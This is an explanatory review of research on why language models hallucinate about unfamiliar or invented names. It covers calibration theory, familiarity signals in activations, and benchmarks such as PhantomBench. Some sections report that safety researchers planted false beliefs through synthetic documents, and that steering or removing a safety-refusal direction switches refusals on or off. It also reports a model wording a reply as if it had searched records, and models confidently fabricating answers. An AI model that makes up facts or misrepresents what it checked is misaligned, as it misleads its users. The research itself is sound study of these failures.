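Suppose a collection of text mentions people's birthdays 10,000 times, always correctly, and 2,000 of those people have their birthday mentioned only once. How likely is the next mention, in a new document, to be about someone whose birthday isn't in the collection?

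The Good-Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing and which I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates the chance that the next mention will be of a birthday not yet seen. It divides the number of facts that appear exactly once by the total number of mentions, which here gives 2,000 / 10,000, or 20%. This works because if we remove one of the 10,000 mentions at random and treat it as the next to arrive, its birthday does not appear in the other 9,999 only if that was its sole mention, which is true 20% of the time.

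The 20% is a share of mentions, not of people. If the other 8,000 mentions were all about 500 celebrities, 2,000 of the 2,500 people in the collection, or 80%, would appear only once, but the estimate would still be 20%.

Now train a model on this collection and let it produce birthday statements freely.

1. Good training makes the model's output resemble real text. In real text, about 20% of birthday statements would be ones that the collection lacks, so about 20% of the model's statements will be too.
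2. Nothing in the collection indicates when those people were born, so the model can only spread its guesses over the possible dates.
3. For each person, one date is right and 364 are wrong. Nearly all of that 20% is therefore false.

The resemblance in the first step is a form of calibration. Kalai and Vempala group statements by the probability the model gives them, and call the model calibrated if each group is as common in the model's output as in real text. A model that repeated only birthdays from the collection would make no errors, but it would not be calibrated, because it would give zero probability to statements that make up a fifth of real text.

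In the worked example, the errors concern people whose birthdays the text never gave. The 2,000 birthdays that appear once are used only to estimate how much is missing, and the model may have learned all of them perfectly. The argument therefore doesn't imply that models get wrong the facts they have seen once.

The 20% is an estimate, and the guaranteed minimum is lower. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They proved that, with a probability of at least 99%,

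error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

where W is the number of wrong answers available for each question (at its smallest) and N is the number of training examples. For birthdays, 2/W is 2/364, or about 0.5%. But with N at 10,000 the next term is about 90%, so the guaranteed minimum is below zero and means nothing. With 100 million mentions and the same 20% share, that term shrinks to about 1.5%, and the guarantee is an error rate of roughly 18%, less any miscalibration. The theorem is useful only for large collections, although language models do learn from large collections.

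### Generating and judging

Kalai and colleagues also connect writing true statements with judging whether a statement is true, which is closer to the problem of unfamiliar names. They imagine a test with the question "Is this valid?". Half the items are true statements, drawn as often as they occur in text, and half are false ones picked at random. Any language model can take this test without further training. It accepts a statement if its probability of producing that statement is above a certain cut-off, and otherwise rejects it. (The cut-off is 1 divided by the number of possible false statements.) In the simplest case, without questions, they prove that

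error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/F − miscalibration

where V is the number of valid statements and F the number of false ones. For birthdays V/F is tiny.

In the example, the model gives every unseen birthday a very low probability because it spreads its guesses over so many. If all of these probabilities fall below the cut-off, the model rejects the 20% of true statements it has not seen. True statements are half of the test, so the error rate in judging is 10%. By the formula, this gives an error rate of about 20% in writing, the same as before.

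The calibration term connects errors in judging statements with errors in writing them. If real text falls below the cut-off 20% of the time, a calibrated model's output must also fall below it 20% of the time, and false statements there vastly outnumber true ones. The same gap in the training text therefore leads the model to reject true birthdays it has never seen when judging, and to make up false ones when writing.

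These errors can occur even when nobody asks about something invented. Kalai and Vempala mention a made-up prompt about "The 15 Elves of San Salami" as a separate cause of false output that their theorem doesn't cover. When a model accepts an invented disease as real, that error is in addition to the ones they predict.

Both papers also stress that the errors are inevitable only for base models, which have completed only the first stage of training. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise said "I don't know" would make no errors. Later training reduces false statements but makes models somewhat less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues blame the remaining errors on scoring that rewards guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

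### Assumptions and objections

The 2024 proof makes several simplifying assumptions. It assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that every fact in the training text is true, and that the documents are independent samples from one unchanging source. It also assumes that false statements greatly outnumber true ones, and that all unseen statements are about equally likely to be true.

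The assumption of error-free text favors the model, since real text contains mistakes that a model can copy. The last assumption is more doubtful, because it rules out educated guesses. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that this assumption leaves a model almost no chance of stating anything both new and true. They assume instead that only some unseen statements are plausible candidates. If each candidate has an even chance of being true, a model that guesses only among the candidates will produce, on average, one discovery for every falsehood.

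They tested this by training models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and DNA changes with given effects. They varied the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data and checked the proposals against results newer than the models' training cutoffs. A higher share led to more correct discoveries. Facts seen once, which predict false statements in the original theory, can therefore also predict true ones if the subject has enough structure.

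Drug and disease names have some structure of this kind. A drug whose name ends in "-mab" is almost certainly a monoclonal antibody, so a model can say something true about a real one it has never seen. The same guess makes its description of an invented "-mab" drug more convincing. Structure in names helps a model answer questions about real things, but doesn't by itself help it tell them from invented ones.

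Another objection is to the mathematics. *Innovation* (2026) shows that, under some of the original assumptions, the guaranteed minimum rate of false statements falls to zero as the training text grows. However, the paper supports much the same conclusion with a different bound that doesn't have this weakness. It proves that a model that goes beyond its training text makes false statements at a rate proportional to how often it does so.

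Miao and Kearns (2025) also tested the theory experimentally in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing actors, title, director, genre and year. As the share of records seen once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records that the models produced rose from about 0 to about 50%. The second share rose only about half as much as the first, but miscalibration also increased, and the theory subtracts miscalibration from the share of records seen once. The exact relationship varied between models, so the researchers relied on its direction, not its size.

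The researchers then deliberately made calibration worse by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, so that the model would favor facts it had learned well. This cut false statements by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. Developers therefore seem able to adjust how often facts appear, both in the simple models and in larger language models trained on biographies. Many currently remove repeated text instead.

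### How an average can hide the tail

A model that states a confidence with each answer is well calibrated if the stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. For example, 90% of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 90% confidence are correct.

That can be true on average and badly wrong for rare things. Suppose that a model answers 1,000 questions, always with 90% confidence.

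| | Questions | Right answers | Share right | Error in the stated 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common things | 900 | 846 | 94% | 4 points too low |
| Rare things | 100 | 54 | 54% | 36 points too high |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | None |

Overall calibration is perfect. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. All 1,000 answers here are in one group with no gap, so the error is zero. If the tester instead grouped the questions by how common their subjects are, the average gap would be 7.2 points.

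A parent whose child has a rare disease will ask mainly about that disease. The answers this parent gets with 90% confidence are right about half the time, and no overall calibration figure would show it. The same mismatch is possible under the theoretical argument's definition of calibration, which also groups statements by probability and not by subject.

A confidence score can be well calibrated and still be useless for choosing which answers to trust. In Brzezinka, some of the models got so many of the Polish questions wrong that a score predicting the same high error rate for every name would be perfectly calibrated.

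In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) examined how models' confidence relates to the popularity of the subject. They asked up to six older models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured confidence by the probability the model gave to the words in its answer, and popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions with a page on the subject. When the models gave wrong answers about films, their confidence was almost unrelated to the film's popularity, with correlations of about 0.05 in all six models. Confidence was more strongly related to how often the film and the wrongly named director appeared together in Wikipedia, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.50.

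Models give a wrong answer about an obscure film nearly as much confidence as one about a famous film, and they give it more if the wrong director is a plausible associate, such as the film's producer. The pattern was similar for songs but not for basketball players, where few documents mention a player and a city together. For players, ChatGPT kept naming the same popular cities, and only 13% of its wrong answers were distinct.

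Confidence in wrong answers averaged 0.765 across the models and subjects. When the researchers adjusted confidence using the popularity of the subject and the answer, and how often the two appeared together, the average fell to 0.254, and expected calibration error fell from 0.356 to 0.050. Frequency information can evidently correct much of the overconfidence, so the models' own probabilities must have reflected it poorly.

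*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports confidence and accuracy on multiple-choice questions, grouped by the popularity of the option the model chose. Confidence stayed between about 0.54 and 0.59 in every band, while accuracy fell from 0.45 in the least popular band to 0.03 in the most popular. This doesn't contradict the findings above, which concern the popularity of the question's subject. An accuracy of 3% is far below what guessing would achieve, so the popular options must nearly always have been wrong. A famous name can therefore draw a model to a wrong answer without lowering its confidence. When the right choice was "None of the above", models picked it 11% of the time and the most popular name 34% of the time.

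Both studies show that confidence follows the answer more than the subject, so hidden overconfidence about rare subjects is likely. To measure it directly, a tester would have to calculate calibration separately for common and rare subjects, as in the table.

Asking a model how well it knows something may not solve the problem. Li and Shi conclude from a test of such self-reports that the answers reflect how prominent something is in text generally, rather than what the particular model knows.

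*TailNLG* (Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues, 2026) measured how predictable names are to six open models and found that rare names are generally less predictable than common ones. A model can therefore have information about how unusual a name is even when its confidence in the answer doesn't reflect it.

### Training on false documents

Like missing text, false text in the training data can affect how well a model tells real things from invented ones, including things the false text never mentions.

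Safety researchers sometimes want a model to believe something untrue, for example to see how it would behave. One method is to train it further on many made-up articles, textbook passages and reports that take the false claim for granted. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, did this with 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, training each copy on about 10,000 documents that asserted one false fact.

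They then gave the models the names of 24 invented things, such as a mineral called "orrenite" and the "Ondari River", and 24 real things of matching types. They asked whether each was real or fictional and compared the probabilities of those two words as the next word in the answer. The separation is the average probability of "real" for the real things minus the average for the invented ones.

| | Original model | After training on false documents |
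|---|---|---|
| Real things | 0.946 | 0.963 |
| Invented things | 0.008 | 0.343 |
| Separation | 0.938 | 0.620 |

Confidence in the real things stayed high, and the whole loss came from greater belief in the invented ones. In signal detection terms, the model may have lowered its threshold for saying "real" without losing sensitivity, its ability to tell real from invented. Confidence in the real things was already near the maximum and had little room to rise, so a model that had become readier to say "real" about everything would produce the same pattern.

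Most of the real things in the test, such as Rolls-Royce, the Abel Prize and the city of Trondheim, were well documented, so the test gives little evidence of how often models mistake rare real things for invented ones.

There is some evidence that models can also become less confident that real things are real. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained two larger models on made-up documents about an AI system's habits. The gap between the models' belief in real things and in made-up ones, measured with similar questions, fell from 87.4 to 31.4 points in Qwen3-14B and from 78.0 to 22.6 in Llama-3.3-70B. Even well-known fiction became more credible to Qwen3-14B, whose probability that Harry Potter is real rose from 1% to 55%.

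They also estimated belief from the models' internal activity, with different results. In Qwen3-14B, the estimated probability for real things fell from 76% to 60%, while that for made-up things rose only from 45% to 50%. The choice of measure may therefore affect whether the damage appears as more false acceptance or as less belief in real things.

The damage is partly avoidable. Nutter and colleagues trained a copy of the model from before its chatbot training, then added the resulting changes to the finished chatbot. The gap stayed at 69.7 points in Qwen3-14B and 66.1 in Llama-3.3-70B, and the models still learned the intended false beliefs. Marking each document with a tag also reduced the drift. Sutradhar and Roger saw something similar in a model they trained on documents about roughly a thousand false facts, with each document preceded by a label stating the fact. That model kept a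 separation of 0.842, even though it was trained on far more false text than any of the 25 copies.

These conditions are extreme because the model reads thousands of documents that agree on one falsehood, all at the end of training. Ordinary web text mixes false claims with a much larger amount of accurate writing. The experiments show that false text can make a model more likely to accept unrelated names as real, but they don't show how much the falsehoods in a normal training collection do so.

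False text in a prompt can make a model stop accepting true statements, without any further training. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, placed 100 made-up statements, presented as true, before questions about real cities, medicines and words. Across 21 open models, statements about unfamiliar invented things generally had a larger effect than statements from well-known fiction. The models often stopped accepting more than half of the true statements they had accepted before.

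## What a model's internal signals show about familiar, obscure and invented names

A model can reply confidently about a name it has learned little about. Researchers can often detect this from the numbers the model computes before it writes the first word. These numbers contain a familiarity signal, a pattern that tracks how much the model has learned about the name. The signal separates famous names from unfamiliar ones very well, but it is much worse at separating obscure real names from invented ones.

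### Reading and changing a model's activity

A language model splits text into words and pieces of words and passes each piece through a stack of layers. Each layer represents each piece as a list of numbers, called activations. Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, has 26 layers and uses 2,304 numbers for each piece at each layer. The layers also copy information between pieces, so in "Who is Robert Lewandowski?" the numbers for the question mark come to depend on the whole question.

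A linear probe is a formula that turns a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, into a single score by multiplying each one by a weight and adding the results. To build a probe, researchers collect activations for names they have labelled, say as real or invented, and a program finds the weights that best separate the two groups. The weights define a direction, and a name scores higher the further its activations lie along it. If the probe also works on names that weren't used to find the weights, the activations contain information about the difference, though the model may not use it.

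A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that learns to rebuild each list of activations from a few patterns in a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers call these patterns features and work out what each one represents by looking at the text that activates it.

Researchers test whether a direction affects the model's replies by steering, which means adding some amount of the direction to the activations as the model runs. If steering towards "familiar" makes the model answer a question it would otherwise decline, the direction can influence that decision, at least when the steering is strong enough.

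### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for features that respond to how well a model knows a name. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, an open database, and had Gemma 2 models complete facts about them. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the names in between.

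Some features were active almost only on one of the two groups, and this held across all four kinds of thing. In Gemma 2 2B, the best "known" feature responded to "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", while the best "unknown" feature responded to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

Those last three are made up, but the researchers found the feature using the names of real Wikidata entries that the model had no knowledge of. The "unknown" features were also active more often on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training cutoffs. So the same features respond to invented things, obscure real things and new real things.

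The features also affect what the model does. The researchers asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made it decline nearly all of them. It also made the model decline to give the birthplace of LeBron James, a world-famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it could lead the model to make things up. For example, the model normally declined to answer a question about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown, but it gave him a date of birth when this feature was strengthened. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

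Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, which had learned only to predict text, before any training in declining questions. Chat training therefore seems to have connected refusals to an existing familiarity signal. The researchers also traced part of the mechanism to components that fetch facts about a name and copy them to the end of the question. Steering the model towards "unknown" makes these components draw less on the name.

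### Not answering as the default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a related mechanism in how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, handles questions about people. They replaced parts of the model with a more readable copy made of 30 million features, then traced how the features influenced one another as the model replied.

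1. Any question in chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features.
2. A person's name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the first group.
3. If the model recognises the name, "known answer" features become active and suppress both groups, and the model answers.

The model therefore declines by default, and recognising a name turns that default off. It said basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. When asked the same question about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, it replied that it could not find "a definitive record" of a sports figure with that name. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

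The tracing shows only that the name Batkin did not turn off the model's default of declining to answer. The wording of the reply is misleading because it sounds as if the model had searched some records, and a user could take it as evidence that no such athlete exists.

The model also declined to name anything written by Josh Batson, who is a real person and one of the paper's authors. It said that he might be a researcher but that it had no reliable information about a specific paper. Lindsey and colleagues found that this reply came from a circuit very similar to the one behind the reply about Batkin. The reply about Batson simply reports that the model doesn't recognize him, and it is the better of the two.

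These are selected examples, and the researchers say their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The circuit is probably only part of the mechanism, since their interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan.

### Recognising a name without knowing the facts

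A model can recognise a name without knowing the fact the user wants. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it gave the title of a famous paper he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the default refusal. When the researchers turned these features down far enough, the model declined to answer. Karpathy's name was familiar enough for the model to attempt an answer, but it couldn't give a correct one, so it guessed a plausible paper in his field.

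*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, July 2026) measured the gap between recognition and knowledge in four Polish Bielik models. The study asked the models who 42 famous Polish athletes and 42 invented ones were. One measure of familiarity was dispersion, which is how widely activity is spread over the model's neurons just before it answers. Dispersion tends to be lower for familiar names. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. It also shows how many of the famous athletes each model described correctly five times out of five.

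| Bielik model | Famous against invented (area) | Fully correct, strict marking | Fully correct, lenient marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.95 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.98 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.96 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 0.97 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model's internal activity separated famous names from invented ones almost as well as the largest model's, but under strict marking the smallest model described none of the famous athletes reliably. Small models usually had the right person and sport but added false achievements, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. The strict marking exaggerates the gap somewhat, because it could also count an answer as wrong if a length limit cut it short.

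This is probably because far more training sentences mention Lewandowski as a footballer than list the titles he has won, so a small model can learn his name long before the details.

For the same reason, the familiarity signal is a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. Among the famous athletes alone, neither dispersion nor a probe consistently separated right answers from wrong ones. Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it is asked the same question several times, did better. Across all the athletes in the study, it separated right from wrong answers with an area of 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger models.

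### Does the signal mark reality or familiarity?

Famous names are both real and familiar, so comparing them with invented names can't show which of the two a model's internal signals track. Brzezinka added a third group of names that are real but obscure, such as minor authors and lower-league athletes. The study covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 names of each type in each group. The results for athletes across the four models were as follows.

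| Pair | Dispersion (area) | Probe (area) |
|---|---|---|
| Famous against invented | 0.95–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Famous against obscure real | 0.97–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Obscure real against invented | 0.70–0.82 | 0.82–0.91 |

The signal separated famous athletes from obscure ones at least as well as it separated famous athletes from invented ones. Famous and obscure athletes are both real, so the signal does not mark whether a name is real. It was worst at separating obscure real athletes from invented ones, the distinction that matters most to a user with an unfamiliar name. Brzezinka concludes that the signal can help a system decide when to look something up, but not whether an unfamiliar name is real.

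The formula for d′ converts the areas for the hardest pair into error rates, on the simplifying assumption that scores are equally spread in both groups. Suppose a developer uses dispersion to reject names and sets the threshold so that 10% of invented athletes get through. The detector would then reject about 49% to 71% of the obscure real athletes, depending on the model. A probe set the same way would reject 26% to 50%. These error rates are too high for the developer to use either method to tell a user that an athlete doesn't exist.

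Even these figures may be too favourable, because the study reports only the layer with the best separation for each model, and the best of many layers will look fairly good by luck alone. When Brzezinka randomly shuffled the labels of the famous and invented names, the best layer still averaged about 0.65, and it reached about 0.7 in roughly one shuffle out of twenty. Luck alone could therefore occasionally produce a result like the smallest model's 0.70 for obscure against invented names.

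Some of the remaining separation could come from the form of the names. The two larger models separated obscure from invented athletes better than the two smaller ones, which might mean that they had retained traces of more obscure athletes. But they also split names into pieces differently. Counting the pieces alone separated the two groups with an area of 0.64 for the larger models, compared with 0.52 for the smaller ones.

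All four models gave more varied answers about obscure real athletes than about invented ones, so a user who asked several times and took consistent answers as a sign that the person exists would, on average, be misled.

No probe can distinguish a real athlete who never appeared in the training text from an invented one, except by the form of the name. A larger model could do better on things that appeared a few times. For example, it might retain a trace of Bangstad syndrome from its database entries and have none of Casper-Lew. But apart from Claude 3.5 Haiku, every model in the experiments described here has 14 billion parameters or fewer, so the experiments show little about how much the largest current models retain.

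### Better results on a larger test

Brzezinka's follow-up study, which used popularity bands, reported higher figures. Its probes separated real from invented names with an area under the curve of 0.934 in Bielik-11B, 0.903 in PLLuM-12B, 0.871 in Gemma-4-12B and 0.859 in Qwen3-14B. None of the 320 test names was used to build the probes.

But the real names in this test ranged from the most popular to the least, so many of them were easy to tell from invented ones. More popular names were easier in 27 of the 48 combinations of model and subject, and harder in none. Even the least popular names had a page on Polish Wikipedia, which many obscure real people don't have. The area of 0.93 covers the whole range, and it may be lower for the names that users most need help with.

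Spelling explains part of the result too. A program that used only short runs of letters, and no language model, separated the real names from the invented ones with an area under the curve of 0.786. The probes scored 0.07 to 0.15 higher, so they were probably detecting something besides spelling. But probes can also benefit from these letter patterns, which may reflect how one tester makes up names, so they could be less accurate on names that users or chatbots invent in other ways.

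### How familiarity affects refusals

The follow-up covered twelve models from four families. It checked only the largest model in each family for refusals, and of those only Gemma-4-12B ever declined to answer. Brzezinka used that model for a steering test on the athletes from the July study. The familiarity direction was the average activation for famous athletes minus the average for the other two groups combined. The table shows how often the model declined before and after steering towards "familiar".

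| Athletes (42 in each group) | Declined without steering | 95% interval | Declined after the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 24% | 14–39% | 0% |
| Obscure real | 81% | 67–90% | 0% |
| Invented | 64% | 49–77% | 0% |

Without steering, the model declined more often for obscure real athletes than for invented ones. The intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that declining meant an athlete was invented. A user who assumed it did would have wrongly dismissed 34 of the 42 obscure real athletes.

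After the push towards "familiar", the model answered every question and made up fluent biographies. After a strong push the other way, it refused to describe any of the famous athletes. Random pushes of the same size never caused a refusal in Polish, and strong ones reduced the output to nonsense, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the effect.

In signal detection terms, the push moved the model's threshold. It could make the model accept everything or decline even famous names, but it did not help the model separate obscure athletes from invented ones. It could hardly have helped, because Brzezinka had combined those two groups when building the direction. A direction built by contrasting obscure names with invented ones would better test whether a model can act on the difference.

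The experiment also covered only one model and one kind of name, and Brzezinka built the direction from the same athletes used to test it. Because the push continued throughout the reply, the experiment shows that the direction can affect refusals, but not that refusals normally depend on it.

Refusals depend on the kind of thing named as well as its familiarity. On the larger set of names, Gemma-4-12B declined in 52% to 64% of its answers about real people, depending on their profession, but in only 3% of those about real cities. It seems especially prone to declining biographical questions.

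Another model's refusals seemed to depend on dates. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B. It refused 147, all about things after its training cutoff, and nearly all of those questions named a year. It refused none of the 153 questions about obscure older facts, although it got about two thirds of them wrong.

### Why three models never declined

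Bielik-11B, PLLuM-12B and Qwen3-14B never declined in 1,600 answers each, even though probes found a familiarity signal in all three. In the July study, the four Bielik models declined only twice in 2,520 answers about athletes, once for an obscure real athlete and once for an invented one.

A signal in a model's middle layers changes the reply only if later layers connect it to a refusal. Chat training can create that connection by including examples in which the model declines to answer. Ferrando and colleagues note that Google included such examples when training Gemma 2. Kazei describes a similar stage for Llama 3, in which Meta generated refusals for questions the model had answered confidently but wrongly. The most likely explanation is that the other three models had too little training of this kind, at least for questions about Polish names.

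The prompt may have contributed, because it told the models to answer in one sentence, which left little room to express doubt. But Gemma-4-12B received the same instruction and often declined to answer. Brzezinka did not test a prompt that invited the Bielik models to say when they were unsure. It is also unknown where inside the three models the connection is missing.

### Signals that detect well but steer poorly

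In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 2 2B on 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real ones. A probe separated the two sets perfectly from the fifth layer on, but the model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

This was an easy detection test, because "Norlandia" is both unfamiliar and obviously invented. One component of the model also separated common real things from obscure ones with an area under the curve of 0.993, which again suggests that the signal tracks familiarity.

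They then tried to steer the model with the directions that detected invented things. One direction, taken from the difference in activations, made the model decline less often and make up more answers. Another, based on the words that typically begin cautious and confident replies, reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40%.

The researchers compared these directions with one that promotes words used in refusals to see why the results were so weak. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosines were −0.06 and 0.12, so moving along either detection direction hardly moves the model towards a refusal. However, 0.12 is well above the roughly 0.02 typical of unrelated directions. The second cosine was between 0.12 and 0.20 across four models from three families.

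The angle doesn't determine how a model behaves, though. A small Llama model had much the same geometry as Gemma but declined every question about invented things, so information about familiarity must have affected its refusals in some other way. Galeone and colleagues warn against using the cosine of the angle to predict whether a model can be steered.

Turning the second detection direction 15 degrees towards refusal worked better. On a harder set of questions, refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for more plausible ones such as the "Treaty of Valmora". Correct answers about obscure real things fell only from 20 of 20 to 19 of 20. But with so few questions, the true rate of false refusals could be as high as about 24%. The "obscure" questions also included one about the capital of Nauru, which is far better documented than a disease with two known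 patients.

These results are weaker than Brzezinka's, where pushing on the familiarity direction controlled refusals completely. The two studies used different models and pushed at different depths. Brzezinka pushed at layer 30 of 48, which left 18 layers to turn the change into a reply, while Galeone and colleagues pushed in the last six of Gemma's 26 layers. That could explain the difference in results, but nobody has tested it directly.

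Steering a model's activations can also change how a reply begins without changing whether the model answers. Kazei found directions in Qwen3-1.7B that turned most made-up answers into replies that opened like refusals, but only about a third of these went on to refuse. The rest went back to answering the question. Forcing the model to start with the same opening words, without changing its activations, produced about the same share of real refusals. Measuring steering by the first word alone therefore overestimates how well it works.

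### Whether abstention has its own direction

Models also decline questions for other reasons, such as safety. If the same internal direction controls every kind of refusal, a change meant for one kind could affect the others.

In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) compared three reasons for abstaining in Qwen3-4B: an ambiguous question, missing knowledge and a harmful request. For missing knowledge, they used pairs of questions that differed only in a name, such as "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" and the same question about an invented novel. They computed a direction for each reason from the difference in average activations.

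Adding the knowledge direction in the middle layers made the model abstain more often on invented things, and subtracting it made the model abstain less often. The three directions overlapped only slightly, with cosines between 0.09 and 0.19, but they still affected one another. In one example, the model gave an uncertain answer when asked who played a made-up film character, but named a nonexistent actress when the researchers subtracted the safety direction. A developer who weakens safety refusals could therefore accidentally make the model more likely to accept invented things as real.

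Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found far more overlap. In six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the cosine between the knowledge and safety directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79. A probe trained on safety refusals correctly identified 80% to 86% of the knowledge cases, while one trained on knowledge refusals correctly identified only 58% to 63% of the safety cases.

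The choice of questions may explain much of the disagreement. Son and colleagues kept only question sets in which all six models declined the questions they should decline and answered the matching controls. Their directions therefore capture the difference between declining and answering, which both kinds of refusal share. Itai and colleagues built their directions from the type of question, regardless of how the model replied. Son and colleagues also matched the topics of their knowledge and safety questions, and found that the features specific to each kind appear mainly in later layers.

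Itai and colleagues compared invented things with real ones but had no separate group of obscure real things, so their knowledge direction may largely reflect familiarity. Adding the direction also made the model abstain more often on questions about real things that it could have answered.

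## How models respond to invented names

A model can have a strong internal signal that a name is unfamiliar and still describe the thing as if it were real. Researchers measure how often this happens by asking models about made-up names. The largest such test is PhantomBench, which Jung and Gonen published in June 2026. The six main models it tested accepted between 7% and 73% of the invented names as real. These figures are hard to interpret, partly because a model can score well by doubting everything and some of the "non-existent" names may describe things that exist.

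### How PhantomBench works

Jung and Gonen started from 17 lists of real names, including medical terms, scientific glossaries, festivals and natural disasters.

To invent technical terms, a program cuts words at common beginnings and endings and joins the front of one to the back of another, so "enteric" and "macromolecule" become "entermolecule". It then replaces half the words of a real term with other words, some real and some blended, so "nuclear chemistry" becomes "entermolecule chemistry".

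For events, works and places, the program combines a common pattern with a rarer phrase. For example, it forms "Battle for Wagner" from "Battle for", which appears in the names of many historical events, and "Wagner", which appears in few.

The program then searches Dolma, a very large public collection of text, and discards any name that appears there. The remaining 62,411 names get the label "non-existent".

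Some of the questions ask whether the thing exists, while others assume it does and ask what it means, when it began or where it happened. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labels each reply as abstaining or not, and any reply that doesn't abstain counts as a false acceptance. On a sample of 120 replies, its labels agreed with those of four human readers about as well as the readers' labels agreed with one another.

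One of the invented events is the "Delta Air train crash". When the researchers asked Gemma 3 12B where it happened, the model placed it in North Tarrytown, New York, and gave it a second name.

### Asking whether a thing exists and asking about it

The table gives the percentage of invented names that each main model accepted, by type of question.

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? | Average |
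|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0 | 13.8 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 7.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 13.8 | 10.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2 | 24.5 | 12.5 | 20.8 | 16.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8 | 50.5 | 23.7 | 38.5 | 33.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5 | 86.7 | 76.7 | 83.5 | 73.3 |
| All six | 16.2 | 33.4 | 22.0 | 28.7 | 25.1 |

On average, the models accepted 16.2% of the names when asked whether the thing existed, and 33.4% when asked what it meant. A model may therefore reject a term when a user asks whether it exists, but define it for a user who assumes it is real.

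A question's assumption that a name is real can't be the whole explanation, though. Questions about dates make this assumption as much as questions about meanings do, yet Llama 3.1 8B accepted only 1.4% of invented names when asked about dates, fewer than when asked whether the names existed. A model can often guess a meaning from the parts of a name, but not a year. Jung and Gonen found a similar pattern. Questions about a term's origin, uses and related terms, which also leave room for a plausible guess, led to more false acceptance than questions about dates and places.

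The rates for dates and places are probably also too low, because a reply with no date or place counts as an abstention even if it implies that the thing exists.

The size of the gap also depends on the kind of name. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 2.8% of invented technical terms in questions about existence and 35.0% in questions about meaning. For invented events, works and places, the rates were almost the same, at 29.3% and 28.6%.

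### False premises inside a task

People often mention a thing in passing while asking for something else. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects whether models correct false premises. They wrote 300 false premises with a model's help and checked each by hand. Most were false claims about real things, such as the one in a request to summarise Einstein's Nobel speech on relativity (he won the prize for his work on the photoelectric effect). A smaller group, called "fictional versions", involved products that did not exist.

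Between January and March 2026, eight models received each premise on its own, then in up to ten versions that made it part of an ordinary task. In a typical version, the user was writing a thesis and wanted about 50 words in a particular format, without extra explanations.

GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the premises when they appeared alone but only 10.0% when they appeared inside tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 99.0% and 68.3%, and Qwen3.5-Plus corrected 98.7% and 79.7%.

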